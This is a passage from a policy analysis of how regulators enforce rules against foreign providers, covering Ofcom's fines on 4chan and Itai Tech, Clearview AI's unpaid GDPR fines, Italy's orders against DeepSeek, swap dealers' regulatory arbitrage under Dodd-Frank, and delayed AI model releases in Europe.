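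The pardons undid some results of enforcement much more easily than others. Under an 1877 Supreme Court decision, a pardon can't return money already in the Treasury, so BitMEX could not recover what it had paid. Pardons also leave civil orders such as the CFTC's injunction in place, because they cover only crimes. BitMEX said after its pardon that it still barred Americans. Binance's 2023 settlement was still useful enough three years later for the Justice Department to review the company's compliance, under the president who had pardoned its founder.

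The damage to deterrence is harder to measure. A founder considering breaking the law today can reasonably hope that political support will reduce the punishment, and that hope weakens the threat of prison, which seems to have mattered most. A new federal prohibition would not solve this, since a president can just as easily pardon people convicted under it or decline to enforce it.

Collecting fines quickly gives some protection against presidential pardons. The government kept what it had collected under BitMEX's first $100 million penalty but lost all of the second. Spreading cases among several authorities gives more protection, because a president can't pardon state offences or cancel a foreign regulator's order. New York's attorney general, for example, had already made KuCoin pay $22 million and leave the state before federal prosecutors charged it.

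## Making an order take effect against a provider abroad

American prosecutors could threaten the founders of BitMEX and Binance with prison, but most regulators of AI services have no comparable threat. After sending an order or a fine to a company abroad, they have to find another way to make the company comply. The table lists five ways, roughly in order of the burden they place on the authority.

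| Means | Providers it works on | How it fails | First sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary compliance | Large firms; small apps that can give up one country cheaply | The provider decides the authority can't hurt it | The service is unchanged weeks after a case opens |
| Fine collected from local assets | Large firms | There is nothing to seize | The provider has no local accounts or property, or applies to dissolve its local company |
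| Recognition by a foreign court | Any provider with assets abroad, but seldom for fines | The court refuses to enforce another state's penalty | The provider answers by citing its own country's constitution |
| Action against individuals | Small apps and founder-led firms whose owners travel | The owners are anonymous or stay in a safe country | The authority has nobody to serve papers on |
| Intermediary order | Small apps and other hosted services | Users get round the block, or the site returns under a new name | A copy of the site appears |

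An order against a provider abroad cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. An authority can pressure the publisher only through the publisher's other business, such as a hosted chatbot, or through the platforms that host the files.

### Compliance without force

Providers obey foreign regulators more often than the record of unpaid fines suggests. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the British regulator Ofcom had sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four had refused, all of them his clients. Preston Byrne is an American lawyer who represents the message board 4chan and campaigns against Britain's Online Safety Act, so he has no reason to exaggerate Ofcom's success. However, a platform that hasn't refused may not have complied either.

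A provider that complies can lose many of its visitors. Pornhub said its British visitors fell by 77% after it introduced age checks, though some probably came back through VPNs. Other pornography sites have accepted that loss. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that a provider it was fining £730,000 had put age checks in place.

A small AI app has the cheaper option of withdrawing from the country. Ofcom opened its investigation into Itai Tech, the company behind the nudification site Undress.cc, on 9 May 2025. Itai Tech blocked users with British internet addresses shortly afterwards. It ignored a formal request for information that Ofcom sent on 24 June, and answered only after Ofcom issued provisional findings in September. In November Ofcom fined it £50,000 for the missing age checks, taking the block into account, and £5,000 for failing to answer on time. Itai Tech paid, and Ofcom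 closed the case on 15 January 2026, according to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025).

The case took about eight months, which is quick, but it is a poor test of enforcement abroad. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that Itai Tech was on the British register of companies and had recently applied to be struck off. A creditor can object to a striking-off, so the company may have paid partly to close without a dispute. A company registered only in the Seychelles would not have had that reason to pay.

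The block keeps most British children off the site, but users abroad or behind a VPN can still upload photographs of British women.

Itai Tech's silence over the summer would have been misleading, because it had already cut off British users. 4chan also failed to answer a request for information, but it did not change its service. An adviser should therefore pay more attention to whether a provider changes its service than to whether it replies.

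### Collecting a fine from local assets

Ofcom gives a company it fines at least 28 days to pay, according to its *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (July 2026). If the company doesn't pay by the deadline, Ofcom can go through the British courts to have the company's British assets seized and sold.

This works on large firms, which rarely let matters go that far and instead go to court in the regulator's own country. In August 2026, TikTok lost its appeal against a £12.7 million fine from the ICO for unlawfully processing the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13 (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). Meta, X and TikTok also lost a joint challenge to Ofcom's demands for data about content moderation (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). The main drawback of enforcement against such firms is delay.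 TikTok was fined in April 2023, so the appeal took more than three years.

Small foreign sites seldom appeal or pay, which helps to explain why Ofcom had collected less than 2% of its fines by October 2026. About two fifths of that money was the £55,000 from Itai Tech, the only foreign or partly foreign AI provider known to have paid.

The providers' conduct is more encouraging. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee on 20 October that four of the fined sites had geoblocked Britain and three were still running unchanged, according to an account relayed by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. That account gives eleven as the number of fines, but Griffiths's figures show that it is the number of providers. Ofcom has apparently failed to change the behaviour of only three of the eleven.

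The law gives a provider that has left Britain little reason to pay a fine. Ofcom confirmed in its July account that non-payment alone is not grounds for blocking. A site can therefore geoblock Britain, ignore the fine and face no further sanction there unless it has British assets.

### Why courts refuse to collect another country's fines

When the provider's assets are abroad, the regulator needs help from a foreign court. The case of 4chan shows how hard that help is to get. The site has no AI product, but it says it has no staff, servers or other operations outside the United States, which puts it in the same position as many small AI companies.

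British law clearly applies to 4chan. The site told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7% of its users were in Britain. That is about 1.4 million people, which easily meets the Act's test of links with the country. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in 2025 for not answering an information request. On 19 March 2026 it added £450,000 for missing age checks, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content and £20,000 for inadequate terms of service, according to RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026). Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* reported that daily penalties of up to a combined £800 a day could run from 2 April to 1 June. Two months of non-compliance would therefore have added less than a tenth to the fines.

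Byrne replied to the £520,000 fine with a cartoon of a giant hamster. City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* quotes his legal argument that 4chan operates only in the United States, where its conduct is lawful and protected by the First Amendment.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued in August 2025, asking a federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom from enforcing the Act against them. Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He ruled that Ofcom is part of a foreign government and is therefore immune from such suits under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather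 than as a shield".

The shield is likely to work if Ofcom tries to collect. Contreras wrote that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, citing a British libel judgment that a court in Washington refused to enforce in 1995. He added that they need not enforce foreign penal judgments even if those judgments are constitutional. These remarks were not necessary to his decision and don't bind other judges, but they describe settled law.

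The rule on penalties is old and not peculiar to America. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) the Supreme Court distinguished penal laws, which punish a wrong against the public, from civil laws, which compensate the person harmed. Ofcom's fines go to the British Treasury, so they count as penal. Turning a fine into a judgment debt in London doesn't help much, because the foreign court can look at what the debt was for. Most American states have also adopted a uniform statute on foreign money judgments, which expressly excludes fines and other penalties.

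The rule has two main justifications. First, a court that collects a foreign fine lets another government exercise its power on the court's own territory. Second, courts want to avoid judging other countries' policies. An American judge who enforced a British fine over pornography but refused a Russian one over news reports would have to explain why only the British government's aims deserved help.

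Governments can agree to relax the rule. EU countries collect some of each other's fines, including traffic fines, under a decision they adopted in 2005. Britain and the United States have no equivalent agreement. The Hague Judgments Convention, which Britain joined in 2025, covers only civil and commercial matters.

A regulator has a better chance of collecting money abroad if the money is for victims. In *Evans v. European Bank* (2004), an Australian appeal court let a receiver appointed in a US Federal Trade Commission case pursue the proceeds of a credit card fraud that were held in Sydney, because the aim was to repay the victims. A government that expects to pursue AI companies abroad could therefore empower its regulator to claim compensation for victims as well as to impose fines. This would help against a deceptive subscription app, whose customers and their losses are easy to identify,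 but would do little about a developer that skipped a safety test.

Dawes accepted on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point be unable to collect its fines ("won't be able to recover that money"). Byrne calls this an admission of defeat, but the concession was about fines, and Ofcom can still ask a British court to have 4chan blocked.

### American proposals to punish the regulator

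Two bills in Congress would go further than refusing to collect. The GRANITE Act is before the House and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act is before the House. According to Byrne, who is campaigning for GRANITE, either would remove the immunity that defeated 4chan's suit and let Americans who receive orders from foreign "censors" sue those agencies in federal court. Contreras had pointed out that Congress could make such a change.

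Shield laws have a long history. Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980 to protect its companies from American antitrust awards. In 2010, Congress passed the SPEECH Act, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. Suing the foreign regulator is more aggressive than these laws, which mainly keep foreign judgments from taking effect at home.

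The share of a fine that Ofcom can enforce against an American company with nothing in Britain (*q* in the earlier formula) is already close to zero. The new bills would mostly reduce *p*, the chance that an authority brings a case, because a small regulator might hesitate if every letter to an American company could lead to a lawsuit in Washington.

The bills would do less for a company such as OpenAI, which has business in Britain that British courts can reach whatever Congress decides. They would do nothing for a Chinese developer. Their effect on AI rules would depend on what counts as censorship. A penalty over a chatbot's answers could well count, and British ministers want to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots. A penalty for failing to secure a model against theft would be much harder to describe as censorship.

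### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Europe's longest attempt to enforce the law against an AI company with no presence there began before ChatGPT existed. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the public internet, converts each face into numbers that describe its features, and stores them in a searchable database. Police forces and security agencies upload a picture and receive similar faces with related information. Clearview says it has collected more than 50 billion photographs, Fortune (2024) reported, and the database may include anyone who has appeared in a photograph online.

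Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for breaking the GDPR. The Greek fine was more than twice that regulator's previous record, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. France also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data and delete the data it held, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In 2023 it charged the company another €5.2 million for ignoring the order. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million and threatened up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. The Dutch authority also found that Clearview had breached its duty to appoint a representative in the EU, according to the European Data Protection Board.

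Those penalties total €95.7 million, or just over €100 million with the additional penalty threatened in the Netherlands. By April 2025 Clearview had paid nothing, according to an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia. The additional penalties in France and the Netherlands increased the debt but did not make it easier to collect.

Clearview responded to the Dutch fine of €30.5 million by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and did nothing that would bring it under the GDPR (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’*, 2024). The company did not lodge an objection in the Netherlands and so lost its right to appeal there, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Its failure to object suggests that it probably did not expect to pay.

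In Britain, Clearview has fought. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in Britain. In 2023 a tribunal cancelled both notices, holding that the ICO lacked jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. The ICO appealed and won in October 2025. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) decided three points about the reach of the law:

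- A private company doesn't escape the GDPR because its customers are foreign governments doing the work of a state.
- Monitoring people's behaviour includes collecting and sorting data about them automatically for possible later use, even if no human is watching.
- The law also covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring that somebody else carries out.

These points matter for AI developers well beyond facial recognition. The second could help a regulator argue that a system monitors people when it builds profiles from scraped data.

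Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not announced a judgment by early December. The company disputes that it monitors anybody, that its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and that the law covers services to foreign states. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) takes this account from Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in the case.

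If the ICO wins, it will have established its power to issue the notices, but the lower tribunal will still have to decide whether Clearview deserved them. The ICO will then need to collect a fine, now more than four years old, in America, where the rule on penalties applies. The deletion order may matter more to the company than the money. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that such an order could end its business, presumably because it can't easily tell which of its billions of faces belong to people in Britain.

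European law has had more effect on Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using the service, and the Dutch authority has warned that using it in the Netherlands is illegal. A police force can't move abroad or ignore a domestic court. These measures help explain why Clearview has no customers in the EU, but they don't remove Europeans' faces from its database.

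The order that most clearly changed Clearview's business came from its own country. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. Getting money from Clearview has been difficult even in the United States. Lawyers estimated that a separate settlement with people in the photographs could be worth more than $50 million, but an appeals court set it aside, partly because of its "meager" benefits for some of them, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

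### Action against individuals

After the fines failed, regulators and campaigners turned to the people who run Clearview. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was looking into holding the directors personally liable. According to Biometric Update, the regulator considers directors liable if they know the company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and choose not to.

In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The GDPR leaves criminal penalties to each member state. Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act sets criminal penalties, which can include prison, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*.

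An Austrian conviction would not get an American executive extradited from the United States, because extradition normally requires that the conduct be a serious crime in both countries, and the United States has no general law against collecting public photographs. The conviction would mainly threaten the executive's freedom to travel, including to countries that would extradite to Austria. That may still matter to the head of a company that wants to sell to governments around the world.

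The method can be powerful when the person does travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when his jet landed near Paris in August 2024. A month later Telegram, which is based in Dubai, announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the internet addresses and phone numbers of users suspected of crimes. Durov is also a French citizen, so the case is weaker evidence of how the method would work on a founder with no ties to the country.

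Small AI apps present a different problem because their owners can be hard to identify. Ofcom says that some providers deliberately incorporate in places where the company register requires little information. Without a name, Ofcom cannot serve court papers on anyone. Identifying an owner takes foreign police and private investigators, so pursuing owners personally is one of the most expensive options, and a small site may earn less than the investigation costs. This option is more promising against a well-known founder whose company is based abroad, but the offence must be serious enough to justify a threat of prison, and a missing risk assessment seldom would be.

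### Orders that bind intermediaries

In an intermediary order, a court tells a payment firm, advertiser, app store or internet provider in its own country to stop dealing with the provider abroad. These firms have local assets and staff to protect, and no foreign judge has to agree to the order. Even Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan, though he calls it censorship of the British people. He also writes that 4chan has already factored in a block and considers it worth accepting.

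Ofcom's version of this power, the "business disruption measure", is slow because a court has to approve it. In an urgent case Ofcom can ask for an interim order, but it must show that the provider is *likely* to be breaking the rules and that the harm is too serious to wait for the end of the investigation. Griffiths told the House of Lords committee that this takes almost as much evidence as a full order. He suggested several changes:

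- Let Ofcom seek an interim order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious harm.
- Make clear that one order can expand to cover new copies of the same site without another hearing.
- Allow an order against a site that has geoblocked Britain or gone offline but could easily return.
- Give Ofcom a power of its own to require urgent temporary action, with safeguards.

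The proposal on copies is the easiest to defend, because a court has already examined the original site. Blocking a site that currently obeys the law is much harder to justify, because it removes part of the reward for obeying. Byrne also objects to blocking before the full enforcement process, and says that Parliament rejected such a power when it passed the Act.

Research on online piracy suggests that blocking orders work better when they cover many sites at once. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied what happened when courts ordered British internet providers to block piracy sites. After the providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly went to other piracy sites or found a way round the block. After they blocked 19 major sites in 2013, people used legal services noticeably more. A regulator that blocks one nudification site should expect a result like the one in 2012, because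 there are many other such sites and a model that removes clothes from photographs is easy to copy. Blocking dozens of them together could make casual use much less convenient, but the effect may be smaller than it was for piracy because there is no legal substitute to draw users away.

When an app depends on subscriptions, ordering payment firms to cut it off works better than ordering internet providers to block it. A VPN doesn't help a customer whose card issuer refuses the transaction. The app can turn to cryptocurrency, but it will lose customers who don't want the trouble. Blocking payments doesn't work against a free product.

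### Italy and DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was offering its product free as an app, a website and open weights when its model R1 became famous in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, what they used it for, whether they stored it in China and how they had trained the model. It gave them 20 days to answer.

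The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, apparently because DeepSeek withdrew it. The companies behind DeepSeek told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante found this answer completely inadequate, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

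Removing the app stopped most new installations. It didn't delete the app from phones that already had it, and Italians could still open DeepSeek's website in a browser. Anyone could also download R1's weights, or use the model through other companies that ran it on their own servers.

How much each gap matters depends on the harm. The Garante was worried that Italians' conversations and personal details would go to China. The website and the installed apps still posed that risk. A person who ran the weights on a computer in Milan sent nothing to DeepSeek, so that route avoided the main problem even though it escaped the order. If the concern had been dangerous instructions from the model, the weights would have been the worst gap.

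The Garante had got more from OpenAI two years earlier. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, but it took ChatGPT offline in Italy almost at once and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age question and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI wanted to keep its market in Italy and the rest of Europe, where other regulators were watching.

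DeepSeek later became more cooperative. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads in South Korea at the privacy regulator's request, and it resumed them in April after revising its privacy policy. That June, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a separate case because DeepSeek had not clearly warned users that its answers might be false. The authority closed the case around the end of the year after accepting binding commitments to improve the warnings. By October 2026 DeepSeek was also among the ten developers that had satisfied the ICO's requests with changes or promises. None of these authorities had to collect a fine or block a website, which suggests that DeepSeek had come to value access to foreign users more than it did in January 2025. The authorities also asked for changes to notices and data practices, which are much easier for a company to accept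 than withdrawing a model.

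## How firms rearrange themselves to escape a rule

A firm that takes a regulator seriously may still avoid doing what the regulator wants by reorganising itself so that the rule no longer applies. In regulatory arbitrage, a firm changes where or how it is legally organised, but little of what it does, to come under a lighter rule. The best-documented case began with a new American statute in 2010 and involved large banks that their regulators could easily reach.

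### What the Dodd-Frank Act required

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after swaps helped bring down several large financial firms in 2008. The Act made swap dealers register with the CFTC and imposed duties on individual trades. Many standard swaps have to go through a clearing house, a company that stands between the two parties, collects collateral from both and pays one if the other fails. The price of each trade has to become public almost immediately. The most common swaps also have to trade on a swap execution facility (SEF), an electronic platform where customers can compare prices from several dealers.

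The banks had a lot to lose from these platforms. Levinson's *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (2015) reported that 16 large banks dominated a business worth an estimated $40 billion to $60 billion a year, and that the new rules would make it easier for competitors to enter. A JPMorgan executive wrote in a 2010 email that making the platforms as different from exchanges as possible was "a major strategic objective" (quoted in Axios, *How Wall Street banks fought to keep control*, 2024).

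Section 2(i) of the Commodity Exchange Act left the CFTC to decide which foreign trades were connected closely enough with American commerce to fall under its swap rules. In the CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013), the answer depended heavily on guarantees. A New York bank usually promised to pay if its London subsidiary couldn't, so the New York bank could have to cover a loss in London. The CFTC's main example was AIG, an American insurer that had guaranteed swaps its subsidiary traded largely from London and that needed about $180 billion of public support in 2008.

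The guidance therefore treated a foreign affiliate with an American guarantee much like an American company. When a CFTC-registered foreign dealer traded with such an affiliate, the CFTC expected the trade to meet the American duties or foreign rules it accepted as comparable. Without a guarantee, those duties did not apply unless the affiliate was a "conduit" that passed the risk of its trades back to an American company.

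### One swap, before and after

Suppose the London subsidiary of a New York bank agrees a five-year euro swap with a French bank registered with the CFTC. Each bank pays the other interest on a sum equivalent to $1 billion, but neither hands over the sum itself. The French bank pays a fixed 2% a year and the subsidiary pays the market rate, which starts at 2%. If the market rate immediately rises to 3% and stays there, the subsidiary pays $10 million a year more than it receives, or $50 million over the life of the swap.

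The New York parent then removes its guarantee, and the two banks decide not to clear the swap voluntarily.

| | With the guarantee | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to clear | Yes | No |
| US duty to trade on an open platform | Yes, from February 2014 | No |
| US duty to publish the price | Yes | No |
| US rules on confirmation and documents | Yes | No |
| Report to a central data repository | Yes | Yes |
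| Group's loss if rates rise to 3% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Who protects the French bank if the subsidiary fails | The clearing house | The parent, if it chooses to |

The parent owns the subsidiary, so the $50 million loss reduces the group's profits with or without a guarantee. The guarantee matters only if the subsidiary runs out of money. Without a guarantee, the parent could then lawfully refuse to cover the remaining loss, and the French bank would bear it. In a private memo to its members in 2014, a Washington lobby for the securities industry said that regulators should encourage banks to remove guarantees because doing so reduced the risk to the American financial system.

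That is right as a matter of contract, but parents sometimes rescue companies they have no duty to rescue. In 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns lent money to two failing hedge funds in the Cayman Islands that it was not legally obliged to support, and the funds still went bankrupt. The CFTC described this episode in its guidance, and eight senators had urged the agency to look beyond explicit guarantees for the same reason. The agency still counted only formal support, perhaps because officials can check a contract more easily than a board's intentions.

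### How the banks removed the guarantees

Citi had warned the CFTC in August 2012, almost a year before the final guidance, that American firms might have to withdraw parent support from their foreign subsidiaries to stay competitive. Goldman Sachs had started preparing even earlier, in March 2012, when it asked clients for standing permission to move their swaps between its companies around the world. A client could then make a deal with Goldman in New York in the morning and have a contract with Goldman in London by the afternoon.

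After the CFTC's chair, Gary Gensler, left at the end of 2013, other banks also pressed clients to sign new contracts without the guarantee. Levinson reports a derivatives lawyer's estimate that the five largest American banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. The paperwork was simple because, under the guidance, a foreign dealer could rely on its counterparty's written statement that no American company guaranteed the swap.

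The prices clients paid hardly changed, which is odd if they valued the guarantee and if, as the CFTC had assumed, a guarantee affects the price of a swap. Perhaps clients expected the parent to rescue its subsidiary anyway, in which case the risk to the United States remained. But some clients had little power to bargain, and JPMorgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank.

Bank executives explained their motives differently, saying that European trading platforms were turning American banks away to avoid CFTC jurisdiction and that foreign clients were threatening to do the same. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body, argued in *A decent weekend. Not much going on…* (2014) that the trades still fell under foreign regulators, whose rules on clearing, reporting and collateral differed little or not at all in substance from American rules.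 That list omits the duty to trade on open platforms, which most threatened the banks' profits. The EU did not introduce a comparable duty until January 2018.

Madigan's *100% not guaranteed* describes an hour-long call in which CFTC staff questioned one bank about removing guarantees from contracts between its London affiliate and about 20 foreign dealers. But the agency would have struggled to call this evasion, because its own guidance said the duties should not apply to a swap without a guarantee.

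Banks also used the guidance's footnotes to avoid the rules. In autumn 2013 the largest banks told swap brokers that footnote 513 left certain overseas deals outside the new trading rules, according to Treasury & Risk's *Banks Take New Tack to Keep Swap Trades Private* (2013). That November, CFTC staff advised that foreign dealers who regularly used people in the United States to arrange trades would generally have to follow the American rules for those trades. Foreign dealers and the foreign affiliates of American banks protested. The staff suspended the advice for registered foreign dealers 12 days after issuing it, then kept extending the suspension for years.

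### What happened to the market for euro swaps

Levinson reported that American banks' monthly trading in the large market for euro interest rate swaps between dealers fell from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. The banks were still trading as much as before, but through London, and those figures did not include that trading.

*Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2018) examined the change using confidential records from LCH, a London clearing house, covering January 2013 to September 2014. SEFs opened in October 2013, and trading on them became compulsory for many swaps in February 2014.

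The researchers first tested whether the new platforms helped customers, and the statute seems to have worked well where it applied. They compared dollar swaps that had to trade on a SEF with similar euro swaps, most of which were traded between parties the American rule didn't cover. After the change, the spread of prices for the dollar swaps narrowed by 12% to 19% relative to the euro swaps, saving customers about $3 million to $6 million a day. Active American customers also dealt with about 1.6 more dealers a month, on top of an average of about nine.

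They also found that the share of euro swap volume between American and non-American parties fell from about 20% to 5%. The fall came entirely from trades between dealers, and customers showed no sign of avoiding the platforms. For dealers with desks on both sides of the Atlantic, the share of euro trading with other dealers handled by desks outside the United States rose from 75% to 95%. Dealers who already worked mainly from Europe hardly changed. Dollar swap trading did not shift either, because so many of the parties were American that avoiding them would have been impractical. ISDA's count, reported by Markets Media, shows a similar fall in euro trades between European and American dealers, from about 25% to about 10%.

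The study shows where the desks were but not which contracts had guarantees, so it can't establish how much of the shift came from removing guarantees. Its data come from a clearing house, so the trades seen moving to Europe were still being cleared. The dealers had apparently escaped the open platforms and the duty to admit competitors to them. The researchers suspect that the dealers wanted to keep new rivals out, but call their results "not direct proof" of that. The JPMorgan email makes the suspicion more plausible.

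### The regulator moves the line

The CFTC tried to regain some of the coverage it had lost. In May 2016 it adopted a separate cross-border rule on collateral for uncleared swaps. That October it proposed that foreign subsidiaries consolidated in an American parent's accounts should count their swaps towards the threshold for registering as a dealer. Removing guarantees would then have been much less useful, because a bank can't easily take a subsidiary it owns out of its accounts.

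The CFTC withdrew the proposal in January 2020. In July it adopted a different rule by three votes to two, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules, But How Much Has Changed?* (2020). Under its 2013 guidance, the agency had looked at "the substance, rather than the form" of an arrangement when deciding who had to register. The new rule recognizes a guarantee only if one party has a legal right to recover from the guarantor. The agency also dropped the conduit test and the idea of regulating foreign firms' trades because people in the United States had arranged them.

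The rule created a category called the "significant risk subsidiary" to cover large risks even where there was no guarantee. The CFTC's chair, Heath Tarbert, described it in *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert* as a large foreign subsidiary whose home country lacked comparable capital and collateral rules and whose parent was not supervised by the Federal Reserve. Berkovitz (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule*, pointed out that the CFTC expected "few, if any" companies to qualify. He added that a number of American banks were already booking more than 10% of their swaps with each other through foreign subsidiaries, and some close to half.

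The majority's best argument was that other countries had adopted similar rules. The CFTC's *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020) cites 16 jurisdictions that had comprehensive collateral rules for swaps by September 2019. A London subsidiary would therefore gain little by leaving American rules for similar British ones. Berkovitz replied that "global financial rescues are American", so American taxpayers might have to pay for a foreign regulator's mistakes.

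Both sides were partly right, and the lesson for other regulators is mostly that the banks moved first. The banks took months to rearrange their contracts, while the EU took almost four years to match the American trading duty and the CFTC took seven to replace its guidance with a binding rule. That rule narrowed the definition the banks had already worked around.

### Why crypto traders seemed to stay put

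*The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (Feinstein and Werbach, 2020) followed trading after regulatory announcements and found no effect on the volume of Bitcoin or Ethereum trading, either within the regulator's jurisdiction or worldwide. The swaps record would suggest a different result, because crypto trading needs no office or warehouse and should be able to leave a country as soon as a regulator speaks. Exchanges serving Americans did sometimes avoid listing other tokens, according to *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (Feinstein and Werbach, 2020). *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (Feinstein and Werbach, 2020) concludes that capital flight should not be a first-order concern for regulators.

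*Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* (Auer and Claessens, 2020) finds a stronger reaction. Prices, transaction volumes and numbers of users all respond substantially to regulatory news, most of all to news about general bans or treatment under securities law. *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, by the same researchers on VoxEU, also describes a shift across borders: when China hinted at strict rules in January 2017, bitcoin trading moved "massively" towards other Asian currencies. These findings and the weaker reaction described earlier may both be right, because the studies used different events and measures, and a hint of a ban in a country with a large share of the market is very different from an average announcement.

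Feinstein and Werbach's paper also appeared in July 2020, before the United States charged BitMEX. At the time, many exchanges could ignore an American rule and keep their American customers. A firm that doesn't expect to be caught has no reason to pay for a new legal structure.

The earlier formula for compliance can include this choice. A firm can comply at a cost of *C*, break the rule at an expected cost of *p* × *q* × *L*, or rearrange itself at a cost of *R*. If it cares only about money, it picks the cheapest option. Suppose compliance costs €400,000, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites as a high estimate for bringing an AI system under the EU's AI Act, and rearranging the company costs €50,000. If breaking the rule carries a 10% chance of a €10 million fine, the expected cost is €1 million, so the firm rearranges itself.

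- A small site abroad might have only 2% of the fine to fear, as Ofcom's record suggests. Its expected cost is €20,000, so it breaks the rule and stays as it is.
- A large company with European assets might have to pay 90%. Its expected cost is €900,000, so it rearranges itself for €50,000.

More enforcement would lead the small site to rearrange itself instead of breaking the rule, unless the legislature or regulator also made rearrangement harder. The swaps case fits this pattern well. The banks took the CFTC seriously, and editing a contract cost them far less than opening their market to competitors. A weakly enforced law can therefore lead few firms to rearrange themselves, and an adviser shouldn't expect that to last once enforcement improves.

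### Which AI models reach Europe late

The best data on how AI companies respond come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

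GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release. It tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 cases probably cover fewer than 68 models, because GovAI seems to have counted models twice if they were held back in both markets. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which together come close to 68.

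The reasons for the delays were inferred from public sources, which may exaggerate the role of regulation. A company whose product isn't ready to launch has an incentive to blame the GDPR. Some delays were also partial. Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app, but developers in the EU could build products on it from the first day.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data, and models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. However, its data end before August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers (Figueiredo 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI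 in Europe*).

In the first five months of 2026, the four companies neither delayed nor withheld any publicly released model in the EU or the UK, but they did restrict some models to selected organisations. GovAI also reports that US export controls made Anthropic pull its Fable and Mythos models, so a model's absence from Europe isn't always a response to European law.

### Similar laws, different delays

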